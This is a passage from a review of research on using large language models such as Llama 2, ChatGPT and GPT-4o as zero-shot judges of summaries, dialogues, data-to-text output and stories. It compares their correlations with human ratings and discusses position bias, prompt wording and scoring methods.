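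The settings probably made the direct scores worse. Liusie and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, so each grade was a random draw, and they limited replies to five tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning and may cut off a reply that opens with a polite phrase before it reaches a number. Shen and colleagues, who turned random variation off and asked for a reason first, found the 13B model better than the 7B model at direct scoring. The settings therefore probably contributed to the flat result for Llama 2.

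The size of this effect is hard to estimate. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) graded the summaries of 20 SummEval articles with ChatGPT and found an average correlation of 0.40 using the most likely output and 0.37 using random sampling. A loss of 0.03 would explain little of the gap for Llama 2, though a model with less concentrated probabilities could lose more.

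The expected scores were obtained with G-Eval's detailed prompts, so some of their improvement over direct scoring may be due to the prompt. Pairwise comparison used prompts as short as those for direct scoring, which makes its gain easier to interpret, but it also combines several changes: a relative question, the use of probabilities, and 30 decisions per summary. The number of decisions seems to matter least. When Liusie and colleagues compared only two summaries of an article, in both orders, FlanT5 3B's ranking for coherence agreed with the experts on 68.0% of pairs, compared with 70.9% when they used all 16 summaries.

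These correlations should not be compared with the pooled ones for Llama 2 in the previous section. The ChatGPT figures that Liusie and colleagues quote are Wang and colleagues' per-source results, and a win ratio compares summaries of the same article, so the other figures are almost certainly per-source too. The fairest available benchmark is therefore Wang and colleagues' per-source results for BARTScore, which were 0.29 for the plain version and 0.39 for the version tuned on news summaries. Pairwise comparison brings the 7B Llama model roughly level with plain BARTScore and the 13B model level with the tuned version.

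Pairwise comparison may help weak judges more than strong ones. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to choose the better of two texts, or call them equal, on 200 random pairs from each of several datasets. This worked less well than having ChatGPT grade each text separately and comparing the grades. They suggest that ChatGPT rates most generated texts as unsatisfactory and so has trouble separating two poor ones. They also treated each comparison as a single decision and didn't build a ranking, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one for Llama 2.

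Chen and colleagues also asked models whether a text was good and used the probability of "yes" as the text's score. On the same 20 articles, this gave an average correlation of 0.38 for text-davinci-003 but only 0.05 for text-davinci-001, an older and weaker model. Reading probabilities can recover a judgement that a written grade obscures, but only if the model is able to make that judgement.

### Podcasts and data-to-text

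Liusie and colleagues repeated the test on summaries of 179 podcasts, with 15 summaries for each. People had graded their overall quality on a four-point scale. The Spearman correlations were:

| Method | System level | Individual summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.739 | 0.251 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, direct | 0.885 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, direct | 0.800 | 0.253 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, pairwise | 0.882 | 0.374 |
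| Llama 2-Chat 13B, pairwise | 0.971 | 0.455 |

Pairwise comparison worked best, even though the podcast transcripts average over 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 can take in only about 4,000. The 7B model's direct scores are an extreme example of the gap between the two levels, as they rank the summarisation programs very well but are useless for judging individual summaries.

Data-to-text programs turn structured facts into sentences. In the WebNLG dataset, each fact is a triple, such as a person, the relation "born in" and a city. Liusie and colleagues used 223 sets of triples, each with texts from eight programs. They included METEOR, a simple automatic metric that measures word overlap with a human-written reference.

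| Method | Fluency | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.443 | 0.429 | 0.627 |
| FlanT5 3B, direct | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| FlanT5 3B, pairwise | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.128 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, direct | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.170 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, pairwise | 0.229 | 0.378 | −0.053 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, direct | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, pairwise | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.535 |

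The 13B Llama model is level with METEOR on fluency and grammar. METEOR does clearly better on meaning (whether the text expresses exactly the facts in the triples), scoring 0.627 to the model's 0.535. METEOR has the advantage of a reference text, which the model is not given.

Pairwise comparison also made two of the models worse at judging meaning. The 7B Llama model fell from 0.170 to slightly below zero, and FlanT5 3B fell from 0.385 to 0.128. Their answers depended almost entirely on which text came first.

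### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a text because of where it appears, regardless of its quality. Liusie and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first text half the time. When comparing WebNLG texts on meaning, Llama 2-Chat 7B chose the first text 98% of the time with one prompt and 90% with the other. The figures for FlanT5 3B were 89% and 85%.

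On SummEval, the bias mostly favoured the second summary instead. Llama 2-Chat 13B chose the first summary in only 18% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the prompt and the quality being judged, and FlanT5 11B did so in 13% to 26%. The paper's text describes the strongest biases there as favouring the first option, but its table shows them favouring the second. The direction also varied by task, as the same 13B Llama model chose the first text 62% to 74% of the time when comparing chatbot replies. The prompt's wording also affected the bias. When judging the consistency of summaries, the 7B Llama model chose the first one 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with the other, which differed mainly in adding the phrase "relative to the passage".

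Showing each pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring any particular text, but doesn't recover the lost information. A judge that always picks the second text gives each text one win per pair, so every win ratio is 0.5 and the texts can't be ranked.

The correction that Liusie and colleagues propose is to adjust the probabilities until the judge picks each position equally often:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha\,p_{ij}}{\alpha\,p_{ij} + (1-p_{ij})}$$

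This is equivalent to replacing the threshold of 0.5 with $1/(1+\alpha)$. Suppose a judge that favours the second position gives text X a probability of 0.30 when X comes first, and gives text Y a probability of 0.15 when Y comes first. With a threshold of 0.5, whichever text comes second wins, so the pair is a draw. If $\alpha$ is 4, the threshold drops to 0.20. X now wins when it comes first, because 0.30 is above the threshold, and also when it comes second, because Y's 0.15 is below it. The researcher can choose $\alpha$ using only the judge's answers over the whole dataset, without human ratings.

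The correction helps most where the bias is strongest. When judging whether a chatbot's reply continued the conversation well, FlanT5 11B chose the first text only 13% to 17% of the time, and the correction raised its correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. For Llama 2-Chat 13B on SummEval, the average correlation rose only from 0.39 to 0.41. Liusie and colleagues also found larger benefits when they used only some of the possible comparisons.

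Correction can't give a model an ability it lacks. On WebNLG's meaning comparisons, the 7B Llama model picked the better text 48.3% of the time before correction and 50.2% after, no better than chance. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%.

### Scoring by likelihood

In all of these procedures, the judge answers a question about the text. BARTScore instead measures how likely the model would be to write the text. *GPTScore* (2023) extends this idea to larger models that can follow instructions. It uses the same formula but gives the model an instruction, such as a request for a fluent summary, along with the source.

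The model doesn't have to produce a grade, so malformed grades are impossible and ties are very rare. On SummEval, Liusie and colleagues report average correlations of about 0.42 for this method with FlanT5 at both 3 and 11 billion parameters, and 0.41 with GPT-3, a much larger proprietary model. With direct scoring, FlanT5 3B reached only 0.13. They give no likelihood results for Llama 2.

*Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on models derived from Llama 2, though for translation. It describes a competition in which teams built judges from a short list of open models without further training. The winning team on translations used likelihood scores from a 13B model based on Llama 2. For English to German, these scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.491 with human ratings, about the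 same as the 0.492 for GPT-4's written grades. Simply asking the same 13B model for a grade gave a correlation of 0.189.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of likelihood scoring. The team put three to five worked examples in each prompt and averaged over ten prompts, so the method was not zero-shot and took a lot of computation. The organisers' table also contains identical baseline figures for two different 13B models, which suggests that one set is a mistake. On an earlier set of translations, the team reported 0.250 for English to German, slightly below the 0.260 from a plain prompt with a 65B model.

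### Asking for an explanation

Asking ChatGPT for an explanation seems to help considerably. Chiang and Lee compared five ways of asking for a grade on SummEval, averaging 20 replies for each. The Pearson correlations below are averages over the four qualities.

| Request to ChatGPT | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A number only | 0.35 |
| A number only, after model-written evaluation steps (G-Eval) | 0.39 |
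| A rating, with no restriction on the reply | 0.43 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 |

The improvement can't be due only to reasoning before the rating. Asking for an explanation after the rating raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.50, even though a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the rating can't influence it. Even the unrestricted replies mostly contained only a number. Chiang and Lee suggest that a request for an explanation leads ChatGPT to choose ratings that are easier to justify, and that these tend to be closer to human ones. This is a guess, but the figures show that the wording of a request can change the ratings without adding any reasoning.

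Chen and colleagues advise against asking ChatGPT to justify a score before giving it. In their experiments, the justifications were formulaic and similar from text to text, which made the scores worse at separating good texts from bad ones. Their findings may differ from Chiang and Lee's because the prompts differed, or because Chiang and Lee averaged over 20 replies.

Neither result necessarily applies to open models. Chiang and Lee tried Falcon-40B-Instruct, then the highest-ranked open model on a public leaderboard, but dropped it because it didn't follow the rating instructions well enough. Better evidence comes from *PrExMe!* (Leiter and Eger, 2024), which tested 720 prompts on seven open models. Two-thirds of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the grade, so they would make up about two-thirds of the best prompts if reasoning made no difference. For four of the models,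 including Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, they made up less than a tenth of the top 2%. Their share was clearly above two-thirds only for TowerInstruct, a 13B model built for translation, where it was 86%. However, replies had a limit of 180 tokens, so some long explanations may have been cut off before the grade.

### Reading scores from inside the model

More recent work also looks for information that the written verdict leaves out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) applies the expected score more widely, recommending the full set of probabilities over grades, for instance by taking the mean grade, instead of only the most likely grade. This may not suit every task. In software engineering, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that methods using the judge's written output agreed best with people, and that judges with over 100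 billion parameters agreed with people much better than those with under 50 billion.

Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before producing its next token. On some comparisons in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, even after showing each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Yet the judges' activations contained signals of which answer was better. Changing activations in the middle layers also changed the verdict, which is some evidence that the verdict depends on what those layers compute.

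To extract a score from activations, researchers usually train a small extra model on labelled examples, so the judge is no longer strictly zero-shot, even though its own weights stay fixed. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), for example, uses individual human ratings to learn a correction to the activations at one layer of a frozen judge. The correction is meant to match the whole spread of human ratings for a text, not just their average. The method improved results across several families of judges.

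Poor labels can ruin the approach. In *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*, Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the activations of open models to predict people's ratings of chatbot replies. It reached an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for written grades from similar models, but the competition's baseline reached 0.34. They attributed the failure to training ratings that used inconsistent scales.

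### How much the wording matters

Plátek and colleagues built these systems for DSTC 11, a 2023 competition in grading chatbot replies. The first open models they used as judges, which predate Llama 2, often continued the conversation instead of grading it. So many of the answers about grammar were malformed that the team submitted random numbers instead. After the competition, they tested Llama 2-Chat 7B only on whether replies were appropriate, and fewer than 1% of its answers were unusable.

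With no examples in the prompt, a revision meant to improve the prompt lowered Llama 2-Chat 7B's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.391 to 0.331. With two examples, the same revision raised ChatGPT's correlation from 0.546 to 0.596. A prompt that suits a proprietary model may therefore be wrong for an open one. Adding fixed examples to the revised prompt raised ChatGPT's correlation from 0.454 to 0.614, but Llama 2's only from 0.331 to 0.376.

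Llama 2's figures are much higher than the 0.07 for direct scoring on SummEval, but they cover replies from several chatbots at once, and telling good chatbots from bad ones is easier than telling good replies from bad ones by the same chatbot. The team's ChatGPT judge scored 0.488 on the full test set but only 0.122 on replies written by ChatGPT.

The Eval4NLP competition is a better test of how much a carefully designed prompt can add, because the organisers also ran a plain prompt on each permitted model. Its summarisation test used 671 summaries of passages from Wikipedia articles created after 15 July 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. These are the Kendall correlations with human scores:

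| Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best entry using models under 25B | 0.633 |
| Best entry using models over 25B | 0.612 |
| Platypus2 70B, plain prompt | 0.600 |
| BERTScore, comparing the summary with the source | 0.578 |
| Orca Mini 7B, plain prompt | 0.560 |
| WizardLM 13B, plain prompt | 0.411 |
| Guanaco 65B, plain prompt | 0.402 |

Among the large models, the best prompt improved on the plain one by only 0.012. The choice of model mattered far more, but larger models were not always better. The plain prompt worked much better with a 7B model than with a 65B one. *Exploring Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics* (Mahmoudi, 2023) used the same 7B model, and its entry scored 0.573 in the organisers' final table, only 0.013 above the plain prompt. The paper itself reports 0.477 for its best prompts. The final score is probably higher because the organisers later removed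 154 summaries with less reliable ratings. The choice of test summaries seems to have mattered more here than the prompt.

The high correlations are also partly due to an easy test. One of the summarisation programs had been trained on patents, and a summary that the organisers reproduce repeats one meaningless sentence over and over. The runner-up among the smaller models asked only for a rating of the summary's syntax, which would be an odd measure of overall quality if the summaries were all reasonably good. On SummEval, the two leading teams reported correlations of 0.45, compared with 0.44 for the plain prompt with Platypus2 70B.

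Leiter and Eger's 720 prompts give the most systematic picture. They combined 24 ways of wording the request, ten answer formats and three overall structures. Some of the requests were neutral, while others were polite, sceptical or threatening. In the first phase they ran every prompt on 320 SummEval summaries. They then chose nine prompts that had done well across the tasks and tried them on the other 1,280. The human score was the average of the four qualities, and the correlations are pooled Kendall correlations for each model's best prompt:

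| Judge | Best of 720 prompts | Best of nine prompts, new summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Platypus2 70B (based on Llama 2) | 0.519 | 0.504 |
| OpenOrca-Platypus2 13B (based on Llama 2) | 0.468 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.442 | 0.252 |
| TowerInstruct 13B (based on Llama 2) | 0.375 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.334 | 0.284 |
| Nous-Hermes 13B (based on the first Llama) | 0.225 | 0.155 |
| BARTScore | 0.155 | 0.140 |

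The first column somewhat overstates performance, because the best of 720 results on a few hundred summaries will include some luck. Llama 3 70B lost almost half its correlation, while Platypus2 70B lost almost nothing. Luck doesn't explain that difference, and the answer format is a likelier reason. Llama 3 70B did best with the answers "bad", "neutral" and "good". None of the nine prompts combined those labels with a request for an immediate answer, and the model's best result among them came from the labels "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous". It even ranked below the 8B model with the smaller set of prompts.

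The prompt format that worked best differed between models. Verbal labels appeared in 90% of the best prompts for Llama 3 70B but in only 8% of those for OpenOrca-Platypus2 13B, which did better with numbers. Moving from a scale of 0 to 100 to one of −100 to 100 left the ranking of the models mostly intact, but switching from the plain verbal labels to the more colourful ones changed it a great deal. A comparison of open judges that uses a single prompt may therefore largely measure which model the prompt suits.

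Platypus2 70B's pooled Kendall correlation of 0.50 is far above Llama 2 70B's average of 0.21 on the same measure, calculated from Shen and colleagues' figures. The prompt can't explain the whole difference, because Platypus2 had extra instruction training, the summaries came from all 16 programs instead of 12, and an average of four grades is less noisy than any one of them. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models built on Llama 2 are inherently poor judges of summaries. The margin over BARTScore is less convincing because Leiter and Eger's BART model, tuned on CNN and Daily Mail stories, had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.21, roughly half of what Shen and colleagues found for a BARTScore variant with the same tuning.

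## Surveys of many judges on dialogue, stories and other rated text

Platypus2 70B, a version of Llama 2 with extra instruction training, did far better on SummEval than Llama 2 70B. A survey of chatbot conversations shows the effect of instruction training more clearly, because it tested several models with and without it.

### Thirty judges of chatbot conversations

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tests 30 models on 12 sets of conversations. Twenty-eight are open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the other two are proprietary models, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 Bison. The models judge single replies in six of the sets and whole dialogues in the other six. Each judgement concerns one of five qualities, such as relevance or specificity for a reply, and coherence or diversity for a dialogue.

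Zhang and colleagues asked the open models a yes/no question, such as whether the reply was relevant to the context, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. This let them test base models too. The Pearson correlations below are averages over the five qualities.

| Judge | Version | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Chat-tuned | 0.272 | 0.468 |
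| Llama 2 13B | Base | 0.216 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Chat-tuned | 0.364 | 0.522 |
| First Llama 13B | Base | 0.353 | 0.382 |
| Vicuna 13B | First Llama, tuned | 0.296 | 0.415 |
| Tulu 13B | First Llama, tuned | 0.444 | 0.564 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | Proprietary | 0.541 | 0.605 |
| ChatGPT | Proprietary | 0.554 | 0.644 |

Chat tuning mattered more than size for Llama 2. It raised the 13B model's correlation by 0.15 on replies and 0.25 on dialogues, while moving from 7B to 13B added at most 0.09. Size mattered much more for the base versions of the first Llama, where the correlation on replies rose from 0.075 at 7B to 0.353 at 13B. The survey included no open model larger than 13B, so it doesn't measure what a 70B model would add.

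The choice of tuning data also made a large difference. Tulu and Vicuna have the same base model and size, but Tulu's correlations are about 0.15 higher on both single replies and dialogues. On single replies, Vicuna did worse than the base model. Vicuna's developers tuned it on 70,000 user-shared conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. Tulu's data include similar conversations and nine other collections, some with human-written instructions.

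Zhang and colleagues credit the diversity and quality of Tulu's data. That seems plausible, but the data needn't come from many sources. Alpaca 7B, fine-tuned on a single set of 52,000 examples generated by a proprietary model, scored 0.326 on replies and 0.525 on dialogues, compared with 0.075 and 0.161 for its base model. It also outscored Vicuna, which is nearly twice its size.

### GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters

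Many of the "human" ratings in this survey came from GPT-4. Most of the 12 datasets lacked ratings for some of the five qualities, and some had ratings from only one person or from people who disagreed a lot. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate these texts five times and used the average. According to the paper's list of missing ratings, GPT-4 supplied 13 of the 30 sets of ratings for replies and 25 of the 30 for dialogues. Only one dialogue dataset, with 125 conversations, has human ratings. The averages for whole dialogues therefore mostly measure agreement with GPT-4.

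The paper also reports results for the strongest models using only human ratings:

| Judge | Replies, all ratings | Replies, human only | Dialogues, all ratings | Dialogues, human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 13B | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.564 | 0.595 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.541 | 0.452 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| ChatGPT | 0.554 | 0.479 | 0.644 | 0.627 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.564 | – | 0.669 |

On dialogues, ChatGPT's lead over Tulu shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03, and a lead of 0.03 is too small to mean much with 125 conversations. Its lead on replies stays at about 0.11.

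The GPT-4 ratings are least trustworthy for specificity. GPT-4 supplied the specificity ratings for five of the six reply datasets, although its correlation with people on this quality is only 0.342. Tulu's correlation for specificity is 0.427 with all the ratings but 0.193 with the human ratings alone. To support their method, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the models on one source of conversations, first with GPT-4's ratings and then with people's. The two rankings correlated above 0.85 for every quality except specificity, where the correlation was 0.551. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's ratings put the models in the right order, though many of the models were so weak that getting the order roughly right was easy.

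Overall reply quality gives the clearest comparison, because all six reply datasets have human ratings for it. Chat tuning seems to have helped Llama 2 13B, whose agreement with those ratings rose from 0.225 to 0.380, but it is doubtful that it helped the 7B model, which scored 0.240 with tuning and 0.259 without. Tulu reached 0.488, ChatGPT 0.542 and GPT-4 0.677.

The survey also got ratings from open and proprietary models by different methods. Zhang and colleagues used probabilities from the open models but couldn't get them from the proprietary ones, so they asked those for written grades from 1 to 5 on all five qualities at once and averaged five runs. Reading probabilities helped Llama 2 a great deal on SummEval, so the open models may have had the better method, though averaging several grades captures some of the same information. The proprietary models had an advantage too, because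 they used the same prompt that GPT-4 used to produce the missing ratings. It is therefore hard to say how much of ChatGPT's lead over Llama 2-Chat comes from the model itself.

Combining open models seemed to close the gap with ChatGPT on dialogues. The average score of the three best open models for each quality had a correlation of 0.643 with human ratings, against 0.644 for ChatGPT. On replies, the correlation was 0.496, below ChatGPT's 0.554. However, Zhang and colleagues picked the three models using the same data, so the correlations would probably be lower on new conversations.

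### Deliberately damaged dialogues

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judges detect flaws in individual conversations. They damaged good dialogues and counted a detection when a judge's score fell by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.55 counts as a detection. The table shows how often four of the judges detected the damage.

| Damage | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Tulu 13B | PaLM 2 Bison | ChatGPT |
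|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in random order | 16% | 14% | 44% | 54% |
| One turn replaced from another conversation | 8% | 13% | 49% | 73% |
| A speaker contradicts an earlier statement | 54% | 65% | 37% | 8% |
| Chatbot repeats parts of its own turns | 67% | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| Chatbot repeats the other speaker | 45% | 12% | 29% | 9% |
| Generic replies, judged on engagingness | 62% | 11% | 30% | 15% |
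| Generic replies, judged on informativeness | 37% | 21% | 33% | 7% |
| Replies with less content | 23% | 24% | 36% | 4% |
| Average | 39% | 23% | 35% | 22% |

Llama 2-Chat 13B had the highest average of the seven models in this test, even though ChatGPT and Tulu agreed more closely with the ratings. It detected repetition and dull replies well, but was poor at detecting when a conversation no longer made sense. ChatGPT had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

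This result probably overstates how well Llama 2 detects damage. The test has no harmless edits as a control, so a judge whose scores vary arbitrarily would also appear to detect damage. The thresholds are the same for yes/no probabilities and for grades from 1 to 5, and the paper doesn't explain how it put the two on a common scale. A judge whose probabilities barely change will fail the test even if they always change in the right direction. That may be what happened to Baize 13B, another open model, which detected under 1% of the damage despite an average correlation of 0.492 on dialogues.

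ChatGPT may also have rated its own writing too highly. Zhang and colleagues used it to write the damaged versions with repetition, generic replies or less content, and it detected at most 15% of these. But it also missed 92% of the contradictions, which people had written, so this bias can't fully explain its poor results. On single replies, PaLM 2 Bison did best, detecting 40% of the damage, while Llama 2-Chat 13B and Tulu each detected 26% and ChatGPT 23%.

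### Conversations with newer chatbots

The conversations in this survey mostly come from chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) argue in *MEDAL* that such material is obsolete. They built a replacement from 600 dialogues in six languages, with one language model playing the user and another the chatbot. They used GPT-4.1 to flag likely problems, then chose a balanced mix of good and faulty dialogues for people to rate. Random selection would have produced few examples of some faults. For example, GPT-4.1 found false statements in only 2.7% of the best chatbot's dialogues, and false statements were the most common weakness among the stronger chatbots.

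Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were consistently better judges of these dialogues than other models, but even the best judges often missed a lack of empathy or common sense. This fits the SummEval results, where agreement with human ratings was lower for better summaries. Correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 on the older conversations therefore likely overstate how well the same judges would do with current chatbots.

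### Twenty datasets with one method

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, avoided two of the problems in the dialogue survey by using only human ratings and asking every model for a written answer. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items. The later version of the paper covers 11 models, including GPT-4o and the open models Llama 3.1, from Meta, and Mixtral, from Mistral. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters, plus a request to answer without explanation.

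The table shows Spearman correlations for some of the datasets with graded ratings. For datasets with several raters, the last column shows the typical correlation between one human rater and the average of all the raters. The Llama 3.1 8B average is calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.1 8B | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
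| SummEval | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 | – |
| NewsRoom | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning about school mathematics | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| Topical Chat (chatbot replies) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat (chatbot replies) | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
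| Average of all 15 graded datasets | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.27 | – |

The two large open models are close to GPT-4o on average. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 70B comes from four of the 15 datasets: two of translations, one of telephone conversations, and Persona Chat, which has only 60 replies. Llama 3.1 70B does at least as well as GPT-4o on news summaries.

In other datasets, judges assign a label instead of a grade, and for these Bavaresco and colleagues report Cohen's kappa. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both average 0.28, and Mixtral 8x22B averages 0.24. On one task, judging whether a one-sentence summary is factually consistent with its article, GPT-4o scored 0.72 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.70, while a single human rater would score about 0.74. The averages are low partly because the models did worse than chance at judging whether conversations were safe. They tended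 to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe".

Size made a large difference within the Llama 3.1 family. The 8B model's graded average was 0.27, compared with 0.43 for the 70B model. The 8B model was nearly as good as the 70B at judging mathematical reasoning but close to useless at judging translations. But the similarly small Mistral 7B scored 0.40 on SummEval, higher than both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.

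### SummEval again

The correlations for SummEval appear to be pooled over all its summaries, so they are roughly comparable with those from Shen and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.44 and the 8B model 0.29, compared with 0.25 for Llama 2 70B in that experiment. The two studies used different prompts, and JUDGE-BENCH includes summaries from four more programs, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the improvement of 0.19 between the two 70B models.

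Another possibility is that the newer models had seen SummEval during training. Bavaresco and colleagues list it among the datasets that may have leaked to language models. If leakage were the main reason for the high scores, we might expect GPT-4o to have benefited too, but its correlation was only 0.35.

GPT-4o scored low partly because Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable answer with a random grade. Only 87% of GPT-4o's answers for SummEval were usable, compared with 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's and all of Mixtral 8x22B's. They allowed proprietary models only five tokens per answer and open models 25, which may have made more of GPT-4o's answers unusable. If the random grades add nothing to the correlation, dividing it by the share of usable answers roughly corrects for them. This raises GPT-4o to 0.40 and Llama 3.1 70B to 0.47, and leaves Mixtral at 0.54.

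GPT-4o also improved when Bavaresco and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed up to 1,000 tokens. Its correlation on SummEval rose to 0.45, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose to 0.48. They did not try this with Mixtral 8x22B because it would have taken too much compute. The open models' lead on SummEval therefore shrinks under fairer conditions but doesn't disappear. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help in other cases, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's correlation on SummEval from 0.29 to 0.24.

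### Qualities, raters and sources of text

The best judge depended on the quality being rated. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a proprietary model from Google, did best on verbosity and on whether a reply was plausible in a conversation. The two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. None of the models was good at judging whether a reply was engaging. A developer who chooses a judge by its average score could easily pick the wrong one for a particular quality.

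On graded text, all the models agreed better with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, though they call this speculative. The difference could also come from the tasks, since experts graded the translations, for example, while lay raters judged the telephone conversations. In one collection of 350 conversations with safety ratings from both groups, the difference was small and inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of −0.13 with experts and −0.18 with lay raters, while Mixtral 8x22B had −0.15 and −0.08.

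The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are biased towards their own writing. But a lower correlation shows only that a judge orders the texts differently from people, not that it scores machine-written text too highly. The tasks differ here too. Much of the human-written text is used to test judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical or a reply is plausible, while much of the machine-written text consists of summaries and translations. Neither comparison can support much of a conclusion unless people and programs do the same task, with the same raters.

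### Judging stories

Simple metrics do badly on stories, so a language model doesn't need to be very good to beat them. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, compared four judges with 72 automatic measures on 1,056 short stories. People had graded the stories on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The stories came from people and from programs older than Llama 2. The judges were ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat 13B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, and StableBeluga 13B, a version of Llama 2 with different instruction training. These are the average Kendall correlations when the prompt asked simply for a rating:

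| Judge | Individual stories | Story-writing programs |
|---|---|---|
| StableBeluga 13B | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| BARTScore | at most 0.18 | 0.57 |
| One human rater | – | 0.73 |

On individual stories, Llama 2-Chat 13B was about as good as the better simple metrics and ChatGPT. StableBeluga 13B did better than all of them. Since it shares a base model with Llama 2-Chat 13B, this again suggests that instruction training matters. The statistical evidence that StableBeluga beat many of the simple metrics is strong, but the evidence that it beat ChatGPT is weaker.

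The 13B Llama 2 model looks far more useful for ranking programs, at 0.65. But this figure depends on only about ten programs, so even StableBeluga's lead over BARTScore, 0.70 to 0.57, could easily be due to chance. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on stories, found the same general pattern of strong agreement on programs and moderate to weak agreement on single stories.

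Chhun and colleagues also tried Llama 2-Chat 7B but discarded its results because it often produced nonsensical conversations between itself and a user. The same model had almost no trouble answering in Plátek and colleagues' test, so whether a small model can judge text at all seems to depend on the task and the prompt.

The judges' ratings got worse when they were given the guidelines that the human raters had used. Llama 2-Chat 13B's correlation for ranking programs fell from 0.65 to 0.45. Asking for an explanation made little difference, although it had helped ChatGPT considerably on SummEval. When given the guidelines and asked to explain its ratings, StableBeluga gave no explanation for 40% of them. People checked 100 of the explanations it did give and found that 31% contained claims the story didn't support.

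### Consistency without agreement

The models judging stories gave very similar ratings when a prompt was repeated. Chhun and colleagues ran every prompt three times and measured agreement between runs with an intra-class correlation, where 1 means the ratings match perfectly. StableBeluga's correlation was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on which quality it was rating. The correlation between different human raters was only 0.28 to 0.56. Such low human agreement limits how well any judge could do, but it doesn't mean that the model's consistent ratings are correct.

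A small study, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), more clearly separates a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from China, each graded 300 answers by a tiny version of GPT-2 three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340. Both were also too generous, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. The human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people can't explain the result. However, such close agreement is unusual for human grades, and the study used only one weak model's answers, so its findings may not apply to better text.

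### Newer evidence on stories

Chhun and colleagues used StableBeluga to grade stories by five newer open models. The models' stories averaged 3.84 to 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for stories by people, and the tuned Mistral model gave similar results. This is weak evidence that the models write better stories than people, because no human raters checked the grades for the newer models. Earlier results showed only that the two judges could rank older, mostly much worse programs.

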